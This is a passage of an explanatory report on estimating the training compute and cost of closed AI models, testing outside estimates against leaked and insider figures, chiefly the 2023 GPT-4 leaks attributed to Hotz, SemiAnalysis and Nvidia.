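# Leaked and insider figures as checks on outside estimates of closed AI training runs

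## How can outsiders estimate a closed training run, and what can an insider figure add?

The training compute of an AI model is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or one multiplication. Researchers write the totals in shorthand, so 2e25 FLOP means 2 followed by 25 zeros. Compute largely determines what a training run costs and correlates with how well the finished model performs. The European Union's AI Act also places extra duties on models whose training compute exceeds a set amount.

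Some developers publish enough for anyone to work out the total. Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, seldom do, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a database of more than 3,700 AI models and fills many of the gaps with its own estimates. Occasionally an insider figure emerges because someone leaks the details of a run, a chief executive mentions a price, or a prospectus for investors lists spending on computing. Such figures are one of the few ways to test outside estimates on closed models themselves. The quality of the test depends partly on how the outsiders made their estimate.

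### Counting operations from the model and its data

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them with its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database, derives a rule of thumb from what happens to each token. In the forward pass the model makes a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter (one multiplication, one addition). The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

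training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

One example is Apertus, an open model from a group of Swiss public institutions. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The rule gives 6 × 7e10 × 1.5e13 = 6.3e24 FLOP. The developers' estimate is 6.74e24 FLOP, about 7 percent higher.

Apertus is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through all of its parameters. Many recent models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The parameters that process any one token are called active parameters, and they are a small share of the total. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones. The formula uses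 only active parameters, so an outsider who used the total would get an estimate about 33 times too high.

Outsiders usually have neither the parameter count nor the token count for a closed model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) identifies only one source of these counts for large proprietary models, the website lifearchitect.ai, and its numbers are themselves estimates.

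### Counting operations from the chips

The other route ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips sit idle while data moves from memory and from other chips.

*EngGPT2* (2026) calculates the total training compute of EngGPT2, a small open model, this way. It reports about 250,000 GPU hours (one GPU, the usual type of AI chip, working for one hour) and an average utilization of about 21 percent. Nearly all the hours were on Nvidia A100 chips, whose peak is roughly 3e14 FLOP per second. Multiplying 250,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3e14 × 0.21 gives 5.7e22 FLOP, which matches the published total.

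Chip counts and training dates sometimes reach the press, and manufacturers publish peak chip speeds. Utilization almost never becomes public, so outsiders use figures from open models. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs. Llama 3.1, the best-known open example, is within that range. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for it, as *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes. EngGPT2 and a much larger recent run were both well below that range.

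That run produced Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to use both formulas. Beam has 501.3 billion total and 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 3.3e24 FLOP. For the second, Reflection ran 6,144 chips, each with a peak of 2.25e15 FLOP per second, for 21.9 days. At full speed they would have performed 2.6e25 FLOP. Only 77 percent of the time went to steps that contributed to the final model, and the rest went to crashes, restarts and other uses of the cluster. Average utilization during those steps was 18 percent. Multiplying the full-speed total by these two percentages gives 3.6e24 FLOP, within 10 percent of the first estimate.

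An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the dates, and who assumed 40 percent utilization with no lost time, would estimate 1.05e25 FLOP, about three times too high. That estimate would be just above the AI Act's threshold of 1e25, when the pretraining run was well below it. Even assuming 30 percent utilization, the bottom of the typical range, would give more than double the right answer.

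Peak speed is also easy to get wrong, because a chip works faster when it handles numbers in a coarser format. For Nvidia's H800 chip, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 9.89e14 FLOP per second for the common 16-bit format and 1.513e15 for an 8-bit one. A wrong guess about the format can therefore change the estimate by about half.

Estimates also depend on where the run is taken to end. After pretraining, Reflection put Beam through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its graded results. This took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips, more than twice the chip time of pretraining, and neither calculation above includes it. Most of those chips were generating attempts rather than updating the model, so chip time is a poor guide to the number of operations. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately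 from the main total. By contrast, the European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, asks developers near the legal threshold to count nearly everything that improved the model, including the generation of private synthetic data that they later threw away. The Commission excludes exploratory research and the training of any larger model from which the new one learned. It also accepts an error of 30 percent, so even a developer's official figure may be approximate.

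### Reading compute off test scores

When outsiders know neither a model's size nor its training hardware, they can still estimate its training compute from its test scores, a method called benchmark imputation. Epoch AI used this method for a list, dating from about mid-2025, of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP.

The researchers first collect scores on benchmarks (standard tests, such as the MMLU and GPQA question sets) for models with known compute. For each benchmark, they fit a curve of score against compute, which is S-shaped because scores flatten out near the bottom and top of a test. They then find the closed model's score on each curve and read off the corresponding compute. Their estimate is the median of these results, so one odd benchmark has little effect.

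Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so comparing a recent model with older ones would make it look larger than it is. Epoch AI therefore restricted the comparison to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. This open-derived estimate uses only the scores of the closed model, and the rest of the data comes from models with published details.

To measure the error, Epoch AI took a model whose compute was known, fitted the curves without that figure, and compared the resulting estimate with the true value. In three of the published cases, it left out the whole Llama 3 family.

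| Model held out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 |

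The mean error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The seven errors in the table also average 2.2, so the test seems to be based on only these seven cases. Five of the seven estimates are too high. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 has the largest error, probably because its developers got unusually good scores from little compute and the method treats efficiency as size.

That weakness grows with time. Epoch AI declined to impute compute for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model came out later than the others, and progress in methods would have inflated the estimate. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they do extra computation while answering and their scores no longer reflect training compute in the same way. Most leading models since then have been reasoning models, and the measured error of 2.2 doesn't cover them.

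DeepSeek-V2's "true" value is itself an estimate, which Epoch AI calculated as 6 × 21 billion active parameters × 8.1 trillion tokens. The test therefore compares imputation with the counting formula. This is reasonable because the formula closely matched both the Apertus developers' own estimate and the figure from Beam's hardware.

### How wide are the error bands?

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three grades, which stand for 90 percent intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 of the stated value in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. An estimate from known hardware and an assumed utilization normally earns "Confident", on the grounds that utilization lies between 30 and 50 percent, though Beam would have narrowly missed that grade.

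The widest band, a factor of 31 each way, applies to speculative estimates. Epoch AI's own example is GPT-4, for which second-hand reports supplied the rough duration and hardware. Epoch AI's central estimate, in the list of models above 1e25 FLOP, is 2.1e25 FLOP, so the band runs from about 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP, nearly a thousandfold range. Almost any figure that a leaker might plausibly invent would fall within it.

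### What "cost" can mean

Many insider figures come in dollars, and a dollar figure is only useful once it is clear what the money bought.

The narrowest meaning of training cost is the cost of the final run at rental prices. Epoch AI defines the final run as the one that produced the released version, excluding the experimental runs that prepared for it. Denain and Wu calculate its cost by dividing the training compute by the compute one chip achieves in an hour, then multiplying the resulting chip hours by the hourly rent. For EngGPT2, 250,000 chip hours at €2 each come to €500,000.

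The same conversion is much less precise for a closed model. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on H800 chips and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. With those ranges, a run of 1e25 FLOP costs between $12 million and $56 million. Converting an exact price back into compute leaves the same nearly fivefold range, and any doubt about the price widens it.

A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, so its accountants may use an amortized cost, which is the share of the hardware's purchase price that belongs to one run, usually plus energy. If a chip costs $35,000 and the owner writes it off over four years of continuous use, each hour costs about $1 before energy, and the run looks cheaper than it would at most rental prices. The purchase price of the whole cluster would make the run look far more expensive, because it includes hardware use that belongs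 to other models trained later.

It is not always clear which of these a reported figure includes. Epoch AI cites projections of OpenAI's 2024 spending, published by the technology publication The Information, that list $3 billion for compute to train models and a separate $1 billion for "research compute amortization". The second item is hard to interpret because, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI hardware that year.

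In its broadest sense, the cost of a model includes all research and development: experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and sometimes salaries. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they found shares of 22.6 and 12.3 percent over roughly the following year. Each share covers all the models a company released in the period, so any single run accounts for less. On these numbers, treating a development budget as the cost of one run overstates that cost at least fourfold, and more than tenfold for OpenAI.

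### What an insider figure has to be like to test an estimate

Insider figures vary in how detailed they are and whether they come from a named source. Anonymous leaks can be the most detailed; the 2023 leaks about GPT-4 included parameter and token counts. Remarks by named executives tend to be vague. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. Some remarks give only relative figures. Inflection, another developer, said that its Inflection-2.5 model took 40 percent of the compute of GPT-4, so an absolute figure for Inflection-2.5 requires an estimate for GPT-4.

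A report of a cluster's size gives the number of chips for the hardware formula, but not the training time or utilization. Company filings are the hardest to dismiss because they carry legal responsibility, but they add up spending across a whole business. For example, the MiniMax and Z.ai figures above rest on documents from the companies' stock-market listings in January 2026. Those documents gave only total spending on computing for research, so Denain and Wu still had to estimate the final runs.

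For any of these to count as a check on an outside estimate, two conditions have to hold.

An insider figure can check an outside estimate only if the two are independent, and many outside estimates already rely on insider figures. Epoch AI worked out the compute of Mistral Large from a known training cost and a cloud company's prices, and that of xAI's Grok models partly from statements by xAI and Elon Musk. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it started from Anthropic's comment that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and derived a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP. Checking that range against the comment would confirm only the arithmetic. Such circular sourcing is easy to miss when the derived number is quoted without its explanation. Outside estimates can also depend on each other. The estimate of 8.4e24 FLOP for Inflection-2.5 is 40 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so any error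 in the GPT-4 estimate carries over.

The insider figure must also be precise enough that it could have contradicted the estimate. Even setting aside its origin, the Claude 3.7 range is a weak test because its top is nine times its bottom. An independent imputation whose correct value was in the middle could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction and still fall inside. The method's average error is only a factor of 2.2, so the imputation would usually pass whether or not it was any good. The estimate has to be definite as well, since few insider figures could contradict one graded speculative, with its factor of 31.

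DeepSeek-V2 comes close to the ideal case, although its numbers were published rather than leaked. Its parameter and token counts were independent of Epoch AI's curves, and they determined the training compute precisely enough to show that the imputed value was 4.6 times too high.

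## What did the 2023 leaks say about GPT-4, and do the numbers agree with each other?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. By mid-July, figures for the model's size, training data, hardware and cost had become public, none of them from OpenAI. The figures are detailed enough to check against each other, and they agree closely. But much of that agreement probably exists because somebody calculated several of the figures from the others.

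### What OpenAI published and what it held back

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. The company did not disclose the model's size, the hardware, the training compute or how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

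OpenAI published some relative compute figures for GPT-4. Before the model finished training, OpenAI predicted its final loss (a measure of prediction error) from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The charts of this work plot compute on a scale where GPT-4 equals 1, so readers can see how much less compute the smaller models used, but can't convert the figures into FLOP.

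The first figure for GPT-4's size appeared ten days after its release, when the news site Semafor reported that the model had 1 trillion parameters. Semafor had spoken to eight people familiar with OpenAI's history. Thompson (2023) quotes the claim on his lifearchitect.ai page about the model. Semafor's figure is little more than half the number most people now repeat.

### Hotz's eight models

The better-known figure, 1.76 trillion parameters, goes back to George Hotz, a programmer who founded the self-driving company comma.ai. In an interview published by the podcast Latent Space on 20 June 2023, he described GPT-4 as "220 billion in each head, and then it's an eight-way mixture model", which multiplies out to that total. Hotz didn't explain how he knew. He said he had rough numbers for the model's weights but knew less about how OpenAI had trained it, and he gave no figure for tokens or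 chips. In the episode notes, the hosts asked listeners not to obsess over the GPT-4 discussion because it was mostly rumor.

Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the PyTorch software library who worked at Meta, responded on Twitter the same day. He wrote that he "might have heard the same" and that people passed such information around but didn't want to say it aloud. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) treats his message as a sign that the rumor was credible. The message is good evidence that researchers at other companies had heard the story before Hotz told it, but much weaker evidence that the story was true, since Hotz and Chintala may have heard it from the same person.

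A hint from Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, should count for more. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed*, Mikhail Parakhin, who led Microsoft's AI work for the Bing search engine, hinted at the mixture design the day before the interview came out. He was in a position to know, but a hint about the design does little to support Hotz's exact numbers.

### The SemiAnalysis report and the deleted thread

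The fuller set of figures came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a newsletter on chips and AI. On 10 July 2023, Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, promised subscribers GPT-4's parameter count, layer count, token count, training hardware and costs. They said only that they had gathered the information "from many sources". The free opening of the report doesn't identify those sources or separate what they said from what SemiAnalysis worked out itself. It puts the model at more than 1 trillion parameters, and the other figures are available only to subscribers.

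That opening also contains an argument that doesn't depend on a leak. A dense model must load every parameter from memory to produce a token. Patel and Wong calculate that eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not load a dense trillion-parameter model fast enough to generate 33 tokens per second, roughly what they think a service needs to keep up with fast readers. But OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older A100 chips. So if the model had more than a trillion parameters, it must have used only some of them for each token. This supports a mixture-of-experts design, but it can't confirm the model's size because it assumes that size.

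The subscribers' part of the SemiAnalysis report was public within a day. On 11 July a Twitter user, Yam Peleg, posted the main figures in a long thread, which he later deleted. Thompson kept the text, and The Decoder reported that the contents also spread through Pastebin, a site for sharing text. Most people who cite the SemiAnalysis figures rely on these copies. The thread also includes guesses, such as Peleg's opinion that OpenAI had collected college textbooks by hand, so it isn't a pure transcript of the report.

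The table below lists the figures in the thread. The right-hand column shows the value that the other leaked figures imply for the same quantity, if there is one.

| Quantity | Leaked figure | Result from the other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 16, of about 111 billion parameters each | none |
| Experts used per token | 2 | none |
| Shared parameters | about 55 billion | none |
| Total parameters | about 1.8 trillion | 1.83 trillion |
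| Active parameters | about 280 billion | 277 billion |
| Training tokens | about 13 trillion, counting repeats | none |
| Chips | about 25,000 A100s | none |
| Duration | 90 to 100 days | none |
| Training compute | about 2.15e25 FLOP | 2.16e25 from model and data; 1.9e25 to 2.4e25 from hardware |
| Utilization | about 32 to 36 percent | 31.9 to 35.4 percent |
| Cost | about $63 million, at about $1 per chip-hour | $54 million to $60 million |

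Some of these numbers changed as people passed them on. In his one-line summary, Thompson turned the 16 experts of 111 billion parameters into 15 experts of 120 billion. Both versions total about 1.8 trillion, so a reader who checked only the total would not notice. He seems to have confused the number of experts with the 15 groups of chips that, according to the thread, OpenAI had split the model across. The Decoder gave the cost as around $63 million but left out the assumed price of $1 per chip-hour, so a figure that depended on that assumption looked like a reported expense.

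### Does the model's size add up?

Each layer of a Transformer has an attention part, which relates tokens to each other, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. According to the thread, GPT-4 has 16 alternative versions of the feed-forward part, the experts, and one set of attention parameters that every token uses. The total is therefore

16 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 1,831 billion

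and the number of parameters active for any one token is

2 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 277 billion.

Both results match the thread's rounded figures of 1.8 trillion and 280 billion.

Hotz's total of 1.76 trillion is 4 percent lower. It is even closer to the 1.776 trillion parameters in the 16 experts without the shared parameters. Two experts of 111 billion each also make 222 billion, almost exactly the size Hotz gave for each of his eight models. He may have heard a garbled version of the same description, in which each pair of experts had become one model. He also mentioned "16 inferences" without explaining them, and that number could have come from the 16 experts.

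The two accounts differ much more on training compute, because Hotz gave no clear number of active parameters. If each token passed through one of his 220-billion-parameter models, 13 trillion tokens would take 1.7e25 FLOP. Two models per token would take 3.4e25, and all eight would take 1.4e26. Hotz's remark that anyone could "spend eight times the money" and get the same result suggests that he pictured eight full training runs. Chintala's version, in which the experts trained on different kinds of data, also resembles a set of separate models more than the thread's single model. So the sources agree on a total of about 1.8 trillion parameters but not on the design, which affects any estimate of training compute.

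Peleg's thread makes one plain error, overstating the number of operations needed to process one token by a factor of a thousand. It gives about 560 trillion, but at two operations per active parameter the correct figure is 560 billion. The thread's figure for an equivalent dense model, 3,700 trillion, has the same error. Somebody evidently doubled the parameter counts and then wrote the wrong unit. The error affects no other number in the table, but it clearly shows that the leak presented a calculated figure as though it were information about GPT-4.

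### Does the compute add up?

The rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives

6 × 277 billion × 13 trillion = 2.16e25 FLOP.

According to the thread, GPT-4 was trained on its text data twice and its code four times. Counting the repeated tokens is correct here because each pass over the same data takes the same amount of compute.

The result is within half a percent of the leaked 2.15e25, which is closer than the inputs justify. "About 13 trillion" tokens could mean anything from 12.5 to 13.5 trillion, which alone would move the result by 4 percent in either direction. The rule itself can also be off by several percent, as it was for Apertus. If OpenAI had measured the total separately, it would probably differ from the result by more than half a percent. Most likely somebody got the leaked total by multiplying the parameters and tokens, and that person could have worked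 at OpenAI, at SemiAnalysis, or anywhere the figures passed through between them.

The leaked hardware figures give a second estimate of the training compute. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12e14 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, so 25,000 of them at full speed would perform 6.1e25 FLOP in 90 days and 6.7e25 in 100 days. At the leaked utilization of 32 to 36 percent, the run would have used between 1.9e25 FLOP (90 days at 32 percent) and 2.4e25 FLOP (100 days at 36 percent). The leaked total is near the middle of this range.

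The leaked utilization range looks as if it was calculated from the total compute, so it may not be a second confirmation. To reach 2.15e25 FLOP, the cluster would need a utilization of 35.4 percent over 90 days or 31.9 percent over 100 days. With the slightly higher 2.16e25 from the formula, the results are 35.6 and 32.1 percent, which round to the leaked 36 and 32. The thread also blames the low utilization partly on failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model. Such failures lower the average over the whole run, which is the kind of average produced by dividing the total compute by what the chips could have done in that time.

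If someone did calculate the leaked utilization this way, using it to recover the compute only reverses the division. A fairer test ignores the leaked utilization and assumes 30 to 50 percent, the typical range for large runs. The chip count and training time then give between 1.8e25 and 3.4e25 FLOP, which includes 2.16e25. With 277 billion active parameters, the test would have failed if the leaked token count had been below 11 trillion or above 20 trillion. The leaked count of 13 trillion passes, but the test is much looser than the original match made it seem.

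The 2.15e25 FLOP figure also excludes some training. According to the thread, OpenAI later added a vision component and trained the model on about 2 trillion more tokens. With 277 billion active parameters, that would add at least 3.3e24 FLOP, or 15 percent, and bring the total to about 2.5e25.

### Does the cost add up?

Running 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days takes 54 million to 60 million chip-hours. At $1 per chip-hour, that costs $54 million to $60 million, slightly less than the leaked $63 million. The cluster would have had to run for 105 days to reach $63 million. Because so many of the inputs are rounded, the gap is too small to be evidence against the leak.

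The assumed price is a bigger problem than the gap. The thread's estimate of about $63 million depends on OpenAI having paid about $1 per A100-hour, and nothing in the thread suggests that anyone had seen an invoice. Six months earlier, *The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, 2023) had used $1.50 per hour, a baseline that SemiAnalysis took from a survey of companies renting large clusters. At that price, the same chip-hours cost $81 million to $90 million. A large customer could well have paid less than the baseline, but the $63 million figure doesn't establish what OpenAI actually paid and is better evidence of how many chip-hours the run used.

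Patel's January article also shows how SemiAnalysis produced such numbers. He explained that a model's theoretical training cost is easy to calculate from its parameter count, token count and architecture. He then calculated it for a series of published models, assuming 40 to 60 percent utilization and the $1.50 price. The July figures for compute and cost look like the result of the same calculation applied to GPT-4's numbers.

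According to another calculation in the thread, by mid-2023 OpenAI could have repeated the pretraining on about 8,192 H100 chips in 55 days for $21.5 million, at $2 per chip-hour. The multiplication is correct. But with 16-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak is 9.89e14 FLOP per second, the run would need 56 percent utilization, which is well above the original run's and above the typical range.

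### What the agreement can and cannot establish

About half of the figures in the table are inputs to the others: the number of experts, their size, the number used per token, the shared parameters, the tokens, the chips and the duration. These are the figures that a person with access to the run could have supplied. The total and active parameters, the compute, the utilization and the cost are calculated from them, and the cost also requires an assumed price.

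The table contains only one comparison between figures that might be independent. One side is based on the model and its data, and the other on the number of chips and the number of days. If one of SemiAnalysis's sources knew the architecture and another knew the cluster, the match would be real evidence, because neither source would have had the numbers needed to produce it deliberately. If a single source supplied everything, or if SemiAnalysis filled a gap such as the token count by working backwards from the hardware, the match shows only that the arithmetic was done correctly. Patel and Wong mention "many sources" in one clause, which isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

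Because the leaked figures agree with each other, they are probably not a careless invention or a mix of figures from two different models. But an informed guess would also have been consistent. Analysts in 2023 knew what clusters large companies could buy, how long a run could reasonably last and what utilization to expect. Anyone who chose plausible values for these would have arrived at about 2e25 FLOP, regardless of how much compute GPT-4 actually used.

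The thread's engineering details are harder to guess. According to Peleg, OpenAI divided the model's 120 layers among 15 groups of eight A100s, so each copy of the model occupied 120 chips. With 1.83 trillion parameters, each chip would hold about 15 billion. If OpenAI stored each parameter and its training adjustment in 16 bits each, they would take up 61 gigabytes per chip. That fits on the 80-gigabyte version of the A100 but not the 40-gigabyte version, so the arrangement was physically possible, though tight. Peleg also gives a batch size (the amount of text processed before each update) of 60 million tokens, or 7.5 million per expert. These two figures agree, because two of 16 experts handle each token and the average expert therefore sees one-eighth of the batch.

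These details make it more likely that someone close to the run was among SemiAnalysis's sources, but they don't show that every number came from such a person. The batch figure can't be used to decide between the rival accounts, because each of Hotz's eight models would also see one-eighth of the batch if each token went to just one of them.

In the June interview, about three weeks before the SemiAnalysis report, a host of Latent Space said GPT-4 had taken "100 person years of training". He was using Hotz's unit, in which one "person" of computing power is 20 petaFLOP per second, or 64 A100s. If the figure refers to chip time, it equals 56 million A100-hours, which is within the later range of 54 million to 60 million.

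The match is striking, but the host gave no source, so his figure could have come from the same rumors or from someone's public estimate. It is also unclear whether he meant the operations the chips actually performed or the time they were in use. If he meant operations, the total would be 6.3e25 FLOP, about three times the leaked figure.

The SemiAnalysis figures don't clearly confirm Hotz's, although The Decoder presented them that way. Patel and Wong say SemiAnalysis had outlined GPT-4's architecture to subscribers in January 2023, five months before Hotz spoke, so he could have heard it from one of them. Epoch AI's similar compute estimate offers no support either, because it draws on second-hand reports.

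### Did Nvidia confirm the figures?

The most important later evidence comes from Nvidia, which made the A100s. At its annual conference in March 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used a model with 1.8 trillion parameters as an example. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024) paraphrases him as telling the audience that this was GPT-4 and that training it had required several trillion tokens. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) is more cautious about the name. It refers to a "GPT-MoE" that many people believed to be GPT-4, and takes a remark by Jim Fan, an Nvidia researcher, as possible confirmation.

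Nvidia used the example again at the Hot Chips conference later that year, where its engineers Tirumala and Wong (2024) showed a chart of model sizes that placed "GPT-MoE-1.8T" after GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Every other model on the chart is a real one that its developers named and described. Nvidia's technical post *Demystifying AI Inference Deployments for Trillion Parameter Large Language Models* uses a "GPT 1.8T MoE" model with 16 experts as its worked example. That number of experts matches the SemiAnalysis account but not Hotz's.

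Nvidia had good reason to know how its largest customers' models worked, because it designs chips and software to run them. Huang probably would not have publicly attached 1.8 trillion parameters to GPT-4 if his engineers knew the number was badly wrong. But the figure had been public for eight months by then, and Nvidia could have borrowed it as a realistic example of a very large model. The number of experts had also leaked already. A correct detail that had never leaked would have been much stronger evidence that Nvidia had its own information.

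Huang also gave a compute figure. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* quotes him as putting the training of a model with trillions of parameters at "30 billion quadrillion floating point operations", or 3e25 FLOP. That is 40 percent above the leaked total, which is close for estimates of this kind. But he may have calculated it quite differently. If he treated all 1.8 trillion parameters as active, he would have reached 3e25 FLOP with only 2.8 trillion tokens, and "several trillion tokens" fits 2.8 trillion as well as it fits 13 trillion. The two totals may be close because he used too many parameters and too few tokens, and the errors cancelled out.

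Nvidia's chip counts are even closer to the leak. In a press report that Yole Group republished, Nvidia claims that training a 1.8-trillion-parameter model used to take 8,000 Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 15 megawatts of power, and that 2,000 of its new Blackwell chips could do it with 4 megawatts. At 16-bit precision, 8,000 H100s have a combined peak of 7.9e18 FLOP per second, almost the same as the 7.8e18 peak of the leaked cluster of 25,000 A100s. Nvidia's count is also close to the 8,192 H100s in Peleg's thread. The numbers would look the same whether Nvidia knew the size of the original cluster from selling the chips or started from the published leak.

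Nvidia adds moderate support for the total of 1.8 trillion parameters. It adds weaker support for the 16 experts, which it used in an example without naming GPT-4, and weaker still for the 25,000 chips, which its figures only imply. The 13 trillion tokens have no comparable support, though the compute depends on them as heavily as on the parameter count.

### Has OpenAI ever confirmed or denied them?

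The Decoder recorded no statement from OpenAI in the summer of 2023, and later surveys still treat the details as secret. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (February 2025) lists GPT-4's structural details as undisclosed, and *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (April 2026) describes its architecture and training compute as withheld. OpenAI's silence is poor evidence for or against the leaked figures, because a company that declines to publish a number has little reason to correct a wrong one. Each correction would help its competitors narrow the range.

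A court could force OpenAI to disclose how it trained GPT-4, because companies in a lawsuit may have to produce internal documents. The most likely case so far is Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, which went to trial in 2026. Hayden Field reported in The Verge that the early exhibits were emails, photos and corporate documents from OpenAI's first years. Those are too old to show how OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

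## How close were outside estimates of GPT-4 before the leaks?

SemiAnalysis published its figures for GPT-4 in July 2023, but outsiders had been estimating the model's training compute since January 2022. Their estimates ranged from about a fifth of the leaked 2.15e25 FLOP to about 1.4 times as much. Epoch AI came within 7 percent, and it can't have copied the SemiAnalysis figure because its own was public well before. But both may have relied on the same earlier report about OpenAI's hardware, in which case the close match is weaker evidence that Epoch AI's estimate was right.

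| Estimate | Date | Method | FLOP | Estimate ÷ leaked total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, question in petaFLOP | opened November 2022, value undated | 24 forecasters | 3.9e24 | 0.18 |
| Forecast before GPT-4's release | February 2023 | guessed chips and duration | 5.6e24 | 0.26 |
| Metaculus, question in FLOP | opened January 2022, value undated | 43 forecasters | 1.3e25 | 0.60 |
| Epoch AI | spring 2023 | second-hand reports of hardware and duration | 2.0e25 to 2.2e25 | 0.93 to 1.02 |
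| Forum calculation | after the March 2023 release | chip count from a bank's research note | 2.9e25 | 1.36 |

The last column measures agreement with the leak. It would measure accuracy only if the leaked total were correct, which OpenAI has never confirmed.

### A forecast from guessed hardware

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out, a forecaster published detailed predictions about it online. To predict its training compute, the forecaster assumed that OpenAI had used 2,000 to 15,000 A100 chips for one to six months, with each chip achieving 1.6e14 FLOP per second, about half its peak. A simulation that drew values from these ranges gave a median of 5.63e24 FLOP, and half of the results were between 3.2e24 and 9.7e24. The leaked total is 3.8 times the median and more than double the upper end of that range.

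Judging by the leaked hardware figures, the forecast's error came almost entirely from underestimating the number of chips. Its median corresponds to about 5,500 chips running for 73 days, while the leaked count is 25,000, or 4.6 times as many. The leaked duration is about 1.3 times as long, but the leaked utilization is only two-thirds of what the forecaster assumed, so those two differences nearly cancel out.

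Better evidence about the number of chips already existed. In May 2020, Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs. A reader of the forecast pointed out that OpenAI had since expanded the cluster, and averaged 10,000 with a bank's figure of 25,000 for OpenAI's next model to get 17,500. With that number of chips and the forecaster's other assumptions, the estimate rises to 1.8e25 FLOP, within 20 percent of the leaked figure.

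### A bank's note about a different model

The forum calculation used the bank's figure directly. After GPT-4's release, a commenter multiplied

25,000 chips × 3e14 FLOP per second × 50 percent × 90 days = 2.9e25 FLOP

and rounded the result to 3e25. The chip count and duration match the leak, so the difference comes from the utilization. At 34 percent, the middle of the leaked range, the same calculation gives 2.0e25.

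The chip count came from Morgan Stanley, not JP Morgan as the commenter said, and it wasn't about GPT-4. *The Memo* (2023), a newsletter from lifearchitect.ai, dates the bank's research note to 10 February 2023. Boughedda (2023) quoted it the same day in *Analysts positive on NVIDIA's ChatGPT, AI opportunity*. The analysts wrote that they thought "GPT 5 is currently being trained on 25k GPUs", which they valued at about $225 million. The hardware news site Wccftech then cited the report but applied the number to "the current model of ChatGPT" rather than GPT-5.

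It is odd, then, that the leak gives exactly 25,000 chips for GPT-4. OpenAI may have used one cluster for both models, or the analysts may have heard a correct number and attached it to the wrong model. The bank's figures work out at $9,000 per chip, close to the price of an A100 and far below that of an H100, so the analysts were probably describing A100s.

It is also possible that someone who compiled the July figures didn't know the chip count and used the one already in circulation, and no public evidence rules this out. In that case, the leaked hardware figures would provide no independent support for the leaked model size and token count.

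Readers also disagreed about the 90-day training time. The commenter had reasoned that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on the same cluster first and finished GPT-4 in August 2022, which left three to four months at most. Another reader replied that GPT-3.5 was available by 15 March 2022, which left at least five months. A run of 150 days would have brought the estimate to 4.9e25 FLOP, more than twice the leaked total. But the time between the two models only sets a maximum length for the run, because OpenAI could have spent part of it on experiments or repairs.

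### Two forecasting questions with different outcomes

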